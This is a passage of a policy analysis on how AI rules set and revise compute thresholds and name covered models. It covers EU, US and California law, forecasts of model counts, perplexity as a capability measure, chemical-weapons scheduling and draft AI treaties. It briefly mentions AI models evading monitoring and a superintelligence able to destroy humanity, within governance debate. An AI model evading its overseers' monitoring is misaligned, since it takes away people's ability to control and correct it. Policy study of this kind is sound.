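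The new November rule is also a hybrid, but it lists the countries it restricts, whereas the framework restricted exports everywhere and listed the countries it favoured. The rule names five countries with a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) and requires a licence for advanced chips sent there, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting conditions. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This gives governments outside the embargoed group a reason to police their own data centres if they want to stay off the list.

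Under the framework, the Brazilian operator could have used its validated status to obtain chips, but not the weights of the best closed models. It now needs a licence for the chips, but no compute-based rule prevents an American developer from sending it the weights.

The Entity List still applies to weights that their developer has not published. So do "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for almost any item if the exporter knows of a prohibited use or user. When the Bureau announced the rescission, it also issued a policy statement that emphasised these controls for chips used to train AI models, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Without the general threshold, however, an unlisted dangerous buyer may be able to obtain weights lawfully if the exporter doesn't know its plans.

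The Bureau can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in April 2025 for Nvidia's sales of its H20 chip to China. This form of naming can take effect within days. But the public usually learns of a letter only if the company discloses it, so outsiders cannot rule out that such a letter covers a developer's model weights.

Congress could give a control a stronger legal basis. In 2024 a House committee approved the ENFORCE Act, which would have given the Bureau clearer authority over exports of AI systems, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. A statute could also settle whether the Bureau may restrict publication, which the framework deliberately avoided.

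### The 50% rule for affiliates of listed companies

In September 2025 the Bureau tried to close the ownership gap in the Entity List. Its Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any unlisted company that is at least 50% owned by listed parties, counting their shares together. If one listed company owns 30% of a data-centre operator and another owns 25%, the restrictions apply to the operator.

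The AI Act applies a threshold first and names companies second, and the Affiliates Rule reverses that order. The government names parent companies, and a numerical test then extends the restrictions to companies the government has never examined. One listing can cover hundreds of subsidiaries, including ones set up after the parent was listed.

This wider coverage makes compliance harder for exporters. They can check a name against a published list in minutes, but tracing ownership through several countries can take weeks and may still give no clear answer. A listed parent can also get below the threshold by selling a small stake and keeping 49%. A test based on control rather than shares would be harder to evade but less predictable.

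The Bureau suspended the rule in November 2025 for one year and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the US-China trade truce. For now, an exporter generally has to treat an unlisted subsidiary as a separate company, but should be suspicious if the listed parent seems to be the real customer. Unless the Bureau extends the suspension again, the 50% test will return in January 2027, and exports to the subsidiaries it covers will need licences without the Bureau having to list each subsidiary.

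## Revising thresholds and removing names

The US control on model weights ended because a new administration wanted to scrap the whole framework. By contrast, the two EU laws and a California statute with its own compute threshold set out how officials should keep the thresholds up to date. Neither EU threshold has changed so far.

### Who can change a threshold

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the compute threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The text on the European Commission's website lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission can also use this power to add benchmarks and indicators for the capability test. Neither the Parliament nor the Council has to approve these changes, but under Article 97 each has three months to object and can extend that period by another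 three. The Commission may, but need not, specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII.

The word "shall" in Article 51(3) has limited force because the article sets no deadline and lets the Commission judge when a change is necessary. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken EU law by failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but legislators had set a deadline of December 2013 for those acts. A government that sued to get a new compute threshold would have a much weaker case than Sweden had.

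Article 33(2) of the Digital Services Act gives the Commission less choice. It must adjust the threshold of 45 million users if the EU's population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level, or from its level at the last adjustment. The new threshold must be 10% of the population, rounded to whole millions. The EU had about 447 million people in 2020, so growth would require an adjustment only at about 470 million, when the threshold would become 47 million. In 2025 the population was about 450 million, still some 20 million below that level.

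California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework. As enacted, SB 53 has no list of names, and no authority can add a model below the threshold or exempt one above it. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 operations can therefore tell from its own count that the model is not covered.

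SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether legislators should update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can work out their status before training and whether outsiders can verify it. Only the legislature can change the threshold. This process is slower than a delegated act, but a yearly report makes it harder for officials to quietly ignore an outdated threshold.

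| Threshold | When officials must consider a change | Who decides | Formula for the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | When necessary to reflect the state of the art | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | None |
| Digital Services Act, 45 million users | When the population has changed by at least 5% | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | 10% of the population |
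| SB 53, 10^26 operations | Every year | California legislature | None |

### The Commission's review of the compute threshold

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member governments on an update at the AI Board's meeting on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital law, which is why the Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold.

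LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note from February, lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had still not committed to an update in April, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft delegated act by early December. If it adopted one this month, the new threshold could not take effect before March 2027 unless the Parliament and the Council both agreed early not to object.

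### Why a fixed number drifts

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the compute of the largest training run would equal a fifth of the largest run's compute a year later and 1/25 after two years. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the EU threshold.

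Epoch AI points out that training methods also improve, so developers can reach the same capability with less compute. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. A developer that uses 10^25 FLOP today gets a much stronger model than it would have got three years ago.

These two trends call for opposite corrections. A regulator that wants to cover only the leading models has to keep raising the threshold, while one that wants to cover every model as dangerous as the best of 2023 has to keep lowering it. Article 51(3) does not specify a direction. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. But someone worried about a fixed danger, such as a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, has reason to object, because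 that danger does not shrink when better models appear.

### Forecasts of the number of models to 2028

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed various compute thresholds. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that are expensive, widely used, highly cited, historically significant or the best of their time. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because the database was probably incomplete for that year.

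They first projected the world's total AI compute. One source suggested growth of 3.4 times a year, and the historical data suggested 6.3 times. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a weighted average of about 4.1. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

Last, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, about 90% of each year's training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. In 2023, for example, the largest was Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and models between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 took up most of the total. They assumed that this pattern would continue, and that the largest model would use between 5% and 50% of all training compute in a year. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with different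 values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median total number of models by the end of each year and the range containing the middle 90% of the results.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
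| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of new models above 10^25 also grows each year in the median forecast, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028.

Kumar and Manning checked their method by "predicting" 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% ranges. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. They estimated 23 models for the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had counted 24. This is a better test because they did not fit the method to that year's data, although they did use the database to set the size of that year's largest model.

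Epoch AI's later list, which runs to about the middle of 2025, contains 33 models with at least 10^25 FLOP. This is very close to 34, the midpoint between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out.

The list also shows how little outsiders know about individual models. Epoch AI could not give a compute figure for eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o1 and o3. It estimated some of the others from their benchmark results, but when it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of the test models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. The Commission could hardly rely on such estimates to decide whether a particular developer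 should have notified it.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 models will exceed the 10^26 threshold by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24. It projects more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its less likely scenarios range from about 10 to about 80 models by 2027. Epoch AI started from spending on the largest computing cluster, the price of computation and the length of training runs, rather than from total compute. The two forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

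Neither forecast gives the number of models in the EU's stricter tier. Kumar and Manning include models that nobody offers in the EU, and they leave out modified versions that could count as new models. Even so, a regulator should plan for many more models than the few it supervises now. If the EU tier matched the median forecast of 77 models by the end of 2026, the Commission's 36-person unit would have about two models per staff member.

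### A threshold relative to the largest training run

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run. At the start of every three-month period, the regulator would identify the model trained with the most compute so far, and the rules would cover any model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much. The median forecast is that this threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with little upward trend, though the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35. A higher cutoff of about a third of the largest run would cover 6 to 8 new models a year, and a lower one of about 3% would cover 20 to 24.

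With Grok 4 as the largest known model, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the present EU figure. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with compute estimates, four are above that threshold, two are at it and 19 are below it. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o would be below it, as would the planned 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model whose developer now has to argue for an exception.

This kind of threshold can jump, however. Before xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the model with the largest training compute estimate on Epoch AI's list was Gemini Ultra, so a tenth of the largest run was 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have raised the threshold more than ninefold at the next update. A model planned at 10^25 FLOP would have gone from twice the threshold to less than a quarter of it because of another company's decision. The threshold would have risen just as far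 if xAI had wasted most of that compute.

The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run. Developers selling in the EU could report it confidentially, but publishing a threshold set at exactly a tenth of that run's compute would reveal the figure. The regulator could avoid this by rounding to a few fixed steps, such as 2, 5 and 10 × 10^25. The threshold could also move several times during a long training run. Applying the threshold in force when training begins would be fairer, but it would cover some models that are no longer near the top when they are released.

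Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the leaders. A relative threshold suits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities and keeps the regulator's workload fairly steady, but it gives no protection if danger begins at a fixed level of compute that more and more developers can reach.

The Digital Services Act already uses a relative user threshold, set at a tenth of the population, and requires a delegated act for each change. An AI version could require the Commission to reset the compute threshold to a tenth of the largest training run each time that run had grown tenfold. At fivefold growth a year, this would happen about every 17 months. The threshold would stay fixed between resets, and the Parliament and the Council could still object to each change. Legislators would have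 to add this duty to the AI Act, but the Commission could follow a similar schedule voluntarily. The US control on model weights used the best published model as its reference point instead.

### Leaving the list

Under Article 33(5) of the Digital Services Act, the Commission must end a designation if the service stays below the user threshold for an uninterrupted year. The extra duties stop four months after the Commission notifies the company. One weak summer would therefore not be enough to take Roblox, which declared 46.6 million users, off the list.

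Stripchat, the adult site whose operator lost its court challenge in October 2026, is the example of a removal so far. The Commission designated it in December 2023, and the extra duties began in April 2024. The Commission ended the designation on 27 May 2025 because the site had spent a year below 45 million users, and the extra duties ran until late September. Stripchat still has to follow the Act's general rules. On the day it announced the removal, the Commission opened an investigation into how Stripchat and three other adult sites protected children, so leaving the list did not excuse possible breaches while the site was on it.

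Removal is less automatic under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission reviews each gatekeeper at least every three years and can reconsider a designation earlier if the facts change substantially. Meta asked it to reconsider Marketplace's designation in March 2024, and the Commission removed the service in April 2025 after finding that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users. This took 13 months, about as long as the waiting period under the Digital Services Act, and the Commission had to investigate first.

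A service can fall below a user threshold by losing users, but the compute used to train an AI model cannot decrease. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP therefore remains covered, however far it falls behind its rivals, unless the Commission raises the threshold or accepts that the model is an exception. A developer whose model the Commission has named can request a reassessment, but the Commission does not have to grant one just because time has passed.

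If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, Llama 3.1 405B would lose the presumption at once and would almost certainly leave the tier, because its capabilities no longer match those of the best models. A more efficient model with the same compute total might still meet the capability test. The Act has no transitional rule for models that fall below a raised threshold. A delegated act would ideally state what happens to them and when the Commission will take them off its public list.

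An automatic exit is harder to justify for AI models than for online services. A platform that loses most of its audience can no longer spread illegal content to a large part of the public, but an old model can do everything it did when it was new. It may become more useful to criminals as people build better tools around it. But defenders have had time to prepare, and an attacker would usually prefer a newer model. Legislators could account for both by letting a model's designation lapse once it has been well behind the leading models for a year, unless the Commission finds that it still poses a particular danger.

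### Perplexity and other measures of capability

A threshold based on what models can do would avoid part of the drift, because a strong model could no longer fall below it just by being trained more efficiently. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going past each limit.

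Perplexity comes from a model's *loss*. For each token in a text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 3 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. OpenAI measures its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, a perplexity of 2.7, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

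Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to stop at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In a passage quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he argued that the urgency of shared standards outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stands. The blog post describes perplexity as a good candidate for one measure among several. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), commenting on the OpenAI post, thought the proposal amounted to saying that there are no limits.

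Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing the training data or the test format, and a limit on loss would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

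Kaplan supported the first point with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists alongside the loss figures:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3, which were both more capable. This is a serious problem for any law that used loss alone, because loss reflects much of the improvement in pre-training but none of the improvement made afterwards. The AI Act's compute count includes reinforcement learning, but it misses better methods and better data, which loss partly captures when they improve pre-training.

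Loss also depends on confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate of two models. For example, a model that gives the right token a probability of 51% every time always ranks it first, and has a loss of 0.67. A second model gives the right token 99% four times out of five, but only 30% the fifth time, when it ranks a wrong token first. Its loss is much lower, at 0.25, even though it is right only 80% of the time. Real models seldom differ this neatly, but a regulator should not treat a small difference in loss as a difference in ability.

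Kaplan also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. A legal limit would need one hidden collection of text, held by the regulator or an independent body. It would also need a score per character rather than per token, because developers split text into tokens differently. The regulator would have to replace the text if it leaked. Neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief, whereas Kaplan raised the possibility of evaluators who work inside the companies.

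He would rather combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The second and third relate more closely than any general score to the loss of human control that worries both companies. They are also harder to measure, and developers and regulators would first have to agree on the tests.

EU officials could adopt some of this without a new law. Article 51(3) lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators to the capability test. It also refers to "thresholds" in a paragraph that contains no number, which suggests that legislators expected the Commission to supply one. But a fixed capability score would also become outdated. Epoch AI found that the best models improve each year by about as much as OpenAI's did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Many ordinary models would soon reach a score that only the leading models reach today, and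 the Commission would again have to choose between raising the threshold and supervising all of them.

### Moving the threshold or naming exceptions

Raising the compute threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would reduce the number of covered models at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24 on Kumar and Manning's median forecast. But the same forecast has 81 models covered at 10^26 by the end of 2028, so the increase would delay coverage of roughly 80 models by about two years.

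If the Commission keeps the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, developers of the other 53 models can each argue for an exception, mostly on the same ground that this much compute no longer produces a leading model. A delegated act would settle that question once and treat competitors alike. France and Germany would also have to argue publicly for a higher threshold, whereas a government could lobby unnoticed for one national company's exemption.

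Individual decisions are better when a model differs from others with similar total compute. A delegated act that releases 53 mostly unremarkable models will also release any unusually capable ones among them. The Commission could still name those individually, but it would have to find them without a notification.

The Commission could reduce this risk by adding a benchmark trigger when it raises the compute threshold. It accepts in its guidelines that a delegated act can create further grounds for notification, so a model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP might have to be reported only if it passed a set score on current benchmarks. Developers of ordinary models would then avoid the stricter duties without having to argue for an exception, and the AI Office would still be notified of the efficient ones. The score would need updating much more often than the compute threshold, perhaps every six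 months, and each update would take at least three months if the Parliament and the Council used their full period to object.

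## Who could name models under an international agreement

When the European Commission names a service, the company that runs it must comply but can challenge the decision in court. American exporters likewise deal with a single agency. An international agreement would have no such body unless its drafters created one. Treaties bind governments, and companies normally have duties only under the laws that governments pass to implement a treaty.

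In March 2026, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reported on how AI tools could make harmful chemicals easier to design. But even with inspectors and 193 member states, it cannot compel a private company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations, as Tech Policy Press points out. The treaty it administers, the Chemical Weapons Convention, is still a useful precedent for AI because it combines a general test with lists of named chemicals, and its members have added to those lists.

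### A ban by purpose and lists by name

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general test, the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or ingredient for making one counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medical research, and keeps types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the Convention's lists, but a state that fills shells with it still violates the Convention.

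Three lists, called schedules, name particular chemicals and families of chemicals. Schedule 1 is for the most dangerous ones with little or no peaceful use. Members weigh a chemical's toxicity, its history as a weapon and its legitimate uses, so they must use judgement, much as the Commission does under Annex XIII of the AI Act. States must declare certain activities involving listed chemicals and accept inspections. Costanzi Research describes these requirements as particularly stringent for Schedule 1.

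A nerve agent made as a weapon is illegal whether or not a schedule names it, but the strict declaration and inspection duties begin only when it is listed. Listing is therefore declaratory for the ban and constitutive for those duties.

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury that June led to a death. Experts from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed the identity of the chemical, which was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Using it was already forbidden, but states did not have to declare it as they would a Schedule 1 chemical.

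### Adding the Novichok agents

OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records how a proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands became a decision. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives the date of entry into force.

| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | Three states submit the proposal | 0 |
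| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, evaluates it | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, recommends adoption | 90 |
| By mid-April 2019 | A member state objects | About 180 at most |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference of all member states adopts the change | 407 |
| 7 June 2020 | The change enters into force | 600 |

After the Council recommends a change, members have 90 days to object. If none does, the change counts as approved without a vote. An objection sends the question to the Conference, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. One state can therefore delay a listing but cannot veto it. If no state had objected, the Novichok listing could have taken effect around October 2019, about eight months earlier than it did.

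Russia submitted its own proposal on 29 November 2018, and a member state objected to the outcome of the Council's meeting on it. The objections caused delays, but they also gave rival governments a reason to negotiate. According to OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), Russia then consulted the three other sponsors and submitted a modified text in September 2019. The Conference adopted both proposals on the same day, after what the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* calls "months of wrangling". Together they added five families of chemicals, the first additions since the Convention took effect in 1997, according to Chemistry World.

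Unlike a full treaty amendment, changes to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention do not need ratification, but national practice can still differ. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* gives 5 February 2021 as the date when one set of changes took effect for Canada, eight months after the general date, although Canada had sponsored one of the proposals.

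In the new entries, the three Western sponsors defined two families of chemicals by structure, allowing side chains of up to ten carbon atoms, so each entry covers a great many related molecules. A list of AI models could similarly cover a named model and anything a developer makes by training its weights further. Otherwise a developer could escape the list with a small modification and a new name.

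The timetable is much less suitable for AI. Slow listing does limited harm for chemicals, because the general ban applies in the meantime and a nerve agent will be as deadly in twenty years as it is today. But if the largest AI training run keeps growing about fivefold a year, it will grow roughly 14-fold in 600 days. By the time a listing took effect, the listed model would probably be far behind the leading ones.

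### What the AI treaty drafts let officials name

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a complete draft treaty in November 2025. The paper containing it, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article I of the treaty bans developing it "by any means", which resembles the Convention's ban by purpose.

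Compute thresholds make this ban easier to apply:

| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an older model | Prohibited |

The draft presumes that AI development exceeding these limits without authorisation is an attempt to create superintelligence, and it has no procedure for rebutting that presumption. The ban starts at a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's stricter duties, and it would rule out training DeepSeek-V3 again.

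MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the institute chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. MIRI kept the thresholds in its *Summary* (2026).

A staff organisation called the Coalition Technical Body would propose changes to the thresholds. Its Director-General could put a change into effect immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and each would have a veto.

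The draft has no list of controlled models, and the Technical Body has no explicit power to name a model trained with less than 10^22 FLOP. If someone trained an exceptionally capable small model, officials would have to lower the threshold for everyone or rely on the draft's separate restrictions on research.

Officials would, however, make many decisions about individual training runs, organisations and sites. Every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the training facility. The Technical Body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities. It could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China could place auditors in "selected high-risk organizations". This comes close to naming developers, but the draft does not specify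 how to select the organisations.

Its most developed list covers facilities. Within 120 days, each country would have to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into sites it had declared to the Technical Body. It would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types and quantities, and update it at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Undeclared chips below the limit would therefore be of little use for a prohibited run.

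A list would be useful for models that already existed when the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using these, so a developer that broke the ban might pass off its new model as an old one. Governments could prevent this by agreeing on a list of existing models when they sign. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly named the warships that each navy had to scrap.

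Other drafts also focus on hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set no compute threshold. Seven include a registry of chip locations, four would require an authority to approve training runs in advance, and only two would license developers or users. The paper selected proposals with detailed enforcement measures, so it may under-represent drafts that focus on institutions. Still, focusing on chips makes sense because an inspector can count the chips in a building, while anyone with access to a model can copy it.

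Some proposals let member states, rather than a technical body, change the threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) draws partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the proposal, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

### Secretariat, vote or home government

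Suppose an agreement used the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a start-up's model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP turned out to match the best in the world. The agreement could let a technical secretariat name the model, put the question to a vote of the member states, or leave the decision to the start-up's own government.

The secretariat could probably name models fastest. If it had the emergency power over names that the Director-General in MIRI's proposed agreement would have over thresholds, it could act as soon as it had good test results. A vote would be slowest. Even without an objection, the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure can take about 360 days: 90 until the Council's recommendation, 90 for objections and 180 before the change takes effect. A home government could act quickly, as the US did with its letter on Nvidia's H20 chips, but only if it was willing.

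The main weakness of leaving the decision to the home government is that it may be unwilling to name a model from a company it wants to succeed. The Commission already faces national lobbying over the EU threshold, and a government that both regulates and sponsors a company would have less reason to resist such pressure.

A secretariat is more independent of the companies, but it depends on whoever funds and appoints it. In MIRI's draft, Executive Council members fund the budget and can recall the Director-General. If the United States opposed the naming of an American model, it could wait for the 30 days to run out. Either country could also block a challenge inspection (an inspection of a suspected site) on its own territory, because the Council must approve each one by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive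 Council vote to stop it.

MIRI's requirement for two inspectors would make it hard for a government to favour its own developer, since a Chinese inspector could stop an American training run. But it would also let either country obstruct a competitor, including one in France or Japan, because the inspectors would not have to give reasons for refusing.

A vote spreads power more widely, but members can trade support on one issue for concessions on another. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) reports that the Conference failed to reach consensus on the OPCW's 2020 budget on the day it adopted the Novichok listings. In 2018 the members had voted, over opposition, on whether the OPCW should identify those responsible for chemical attacks. CBW Events describes the political damage from that vote, including a dispute over the following year's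 budget. Contested votes on the leading AI companies of rival powers could do at least as much damage.

Confidentiality is a reason to let the home government name models, since it may already have the developer's test results and would not need to send them abroad. If members voted on each listing, they would all want to see some evidence first, and it would be dangerous to give nearly 200 governments detailed results on a model's ability to help with weapons. A secretariat could examine the evidence itself and circulate a summary.

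MIRI's draft protects training data on site but requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A French company's secrets could therefore reach the home governments of its main competitors. A companion draft, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, is more protective. Its international agency would keep information about a declared training run to itself unless it found a violation, and would then inform all the parties.

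The companion draft also lets countries appeal excessive delays to the agency's director or council. MIRI's November draft has a general procedure for disputes between countries, which requires an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. Neither procedure lets a developer appeal directly, so if a secretariat or a conference named the start-up's model, the start-up would have to persuade its government to object. If its home government named the model, it could usually go to a national court.

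No single body does well on all four counts, but drafters could give roles to more than one. Each government would list its own developers' models, and the secretariat could provisionally add a model that a government had left out. The addition would become permanent unless a member objected within a fixed period. An objection would lead to a vote, and the duties that come with listing would stay in force in the meantime. MIRI's 30 days might be long enough for a council of two, but a larger membership would need more time.

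Outside checks would still be needed, because a government could leave out a model and hide the chips that trained it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI estimates that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They also warn that satellites may miss data centres with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

### Precedents and untested proposals

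| Arrangement | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Governments name items in the treaty itself | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 |
| Member states add names after a staff evaluation | Chemical Weapons Convention, 2019 |
| Each country declares its own facilities for inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention; nuclear safeguards |
| A technical body changes an AI compute threshold for 30 days | None in use; MIRI draft |
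| An international body pauses a particular training run | None in use; MIRI draft and its companion |
| Inspectors from two rival powers approve each large run | None in use; MIRI draft |
| A secretariat provisionally names an AI model | None in use, and not in the MIRI draft |

Declared facilities have the longest record. Scher and colleagues report that countries have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. They also caution that a precedent shows an arrangement is politically and practically feasible, but not that it would work for AI.

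The European Commission is the closest existing model for an international body that names companies. Its powers come from treaties among 27 countries, which shows that governments can create an authority whose decisions bind companies directly. But those governments also gave the EU a parliament that can block some of the Commission's measures and courts that can annul its decisions. A secretariat with the Commission's power to name companies but none of those checks would go much further than anything the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have accepted.
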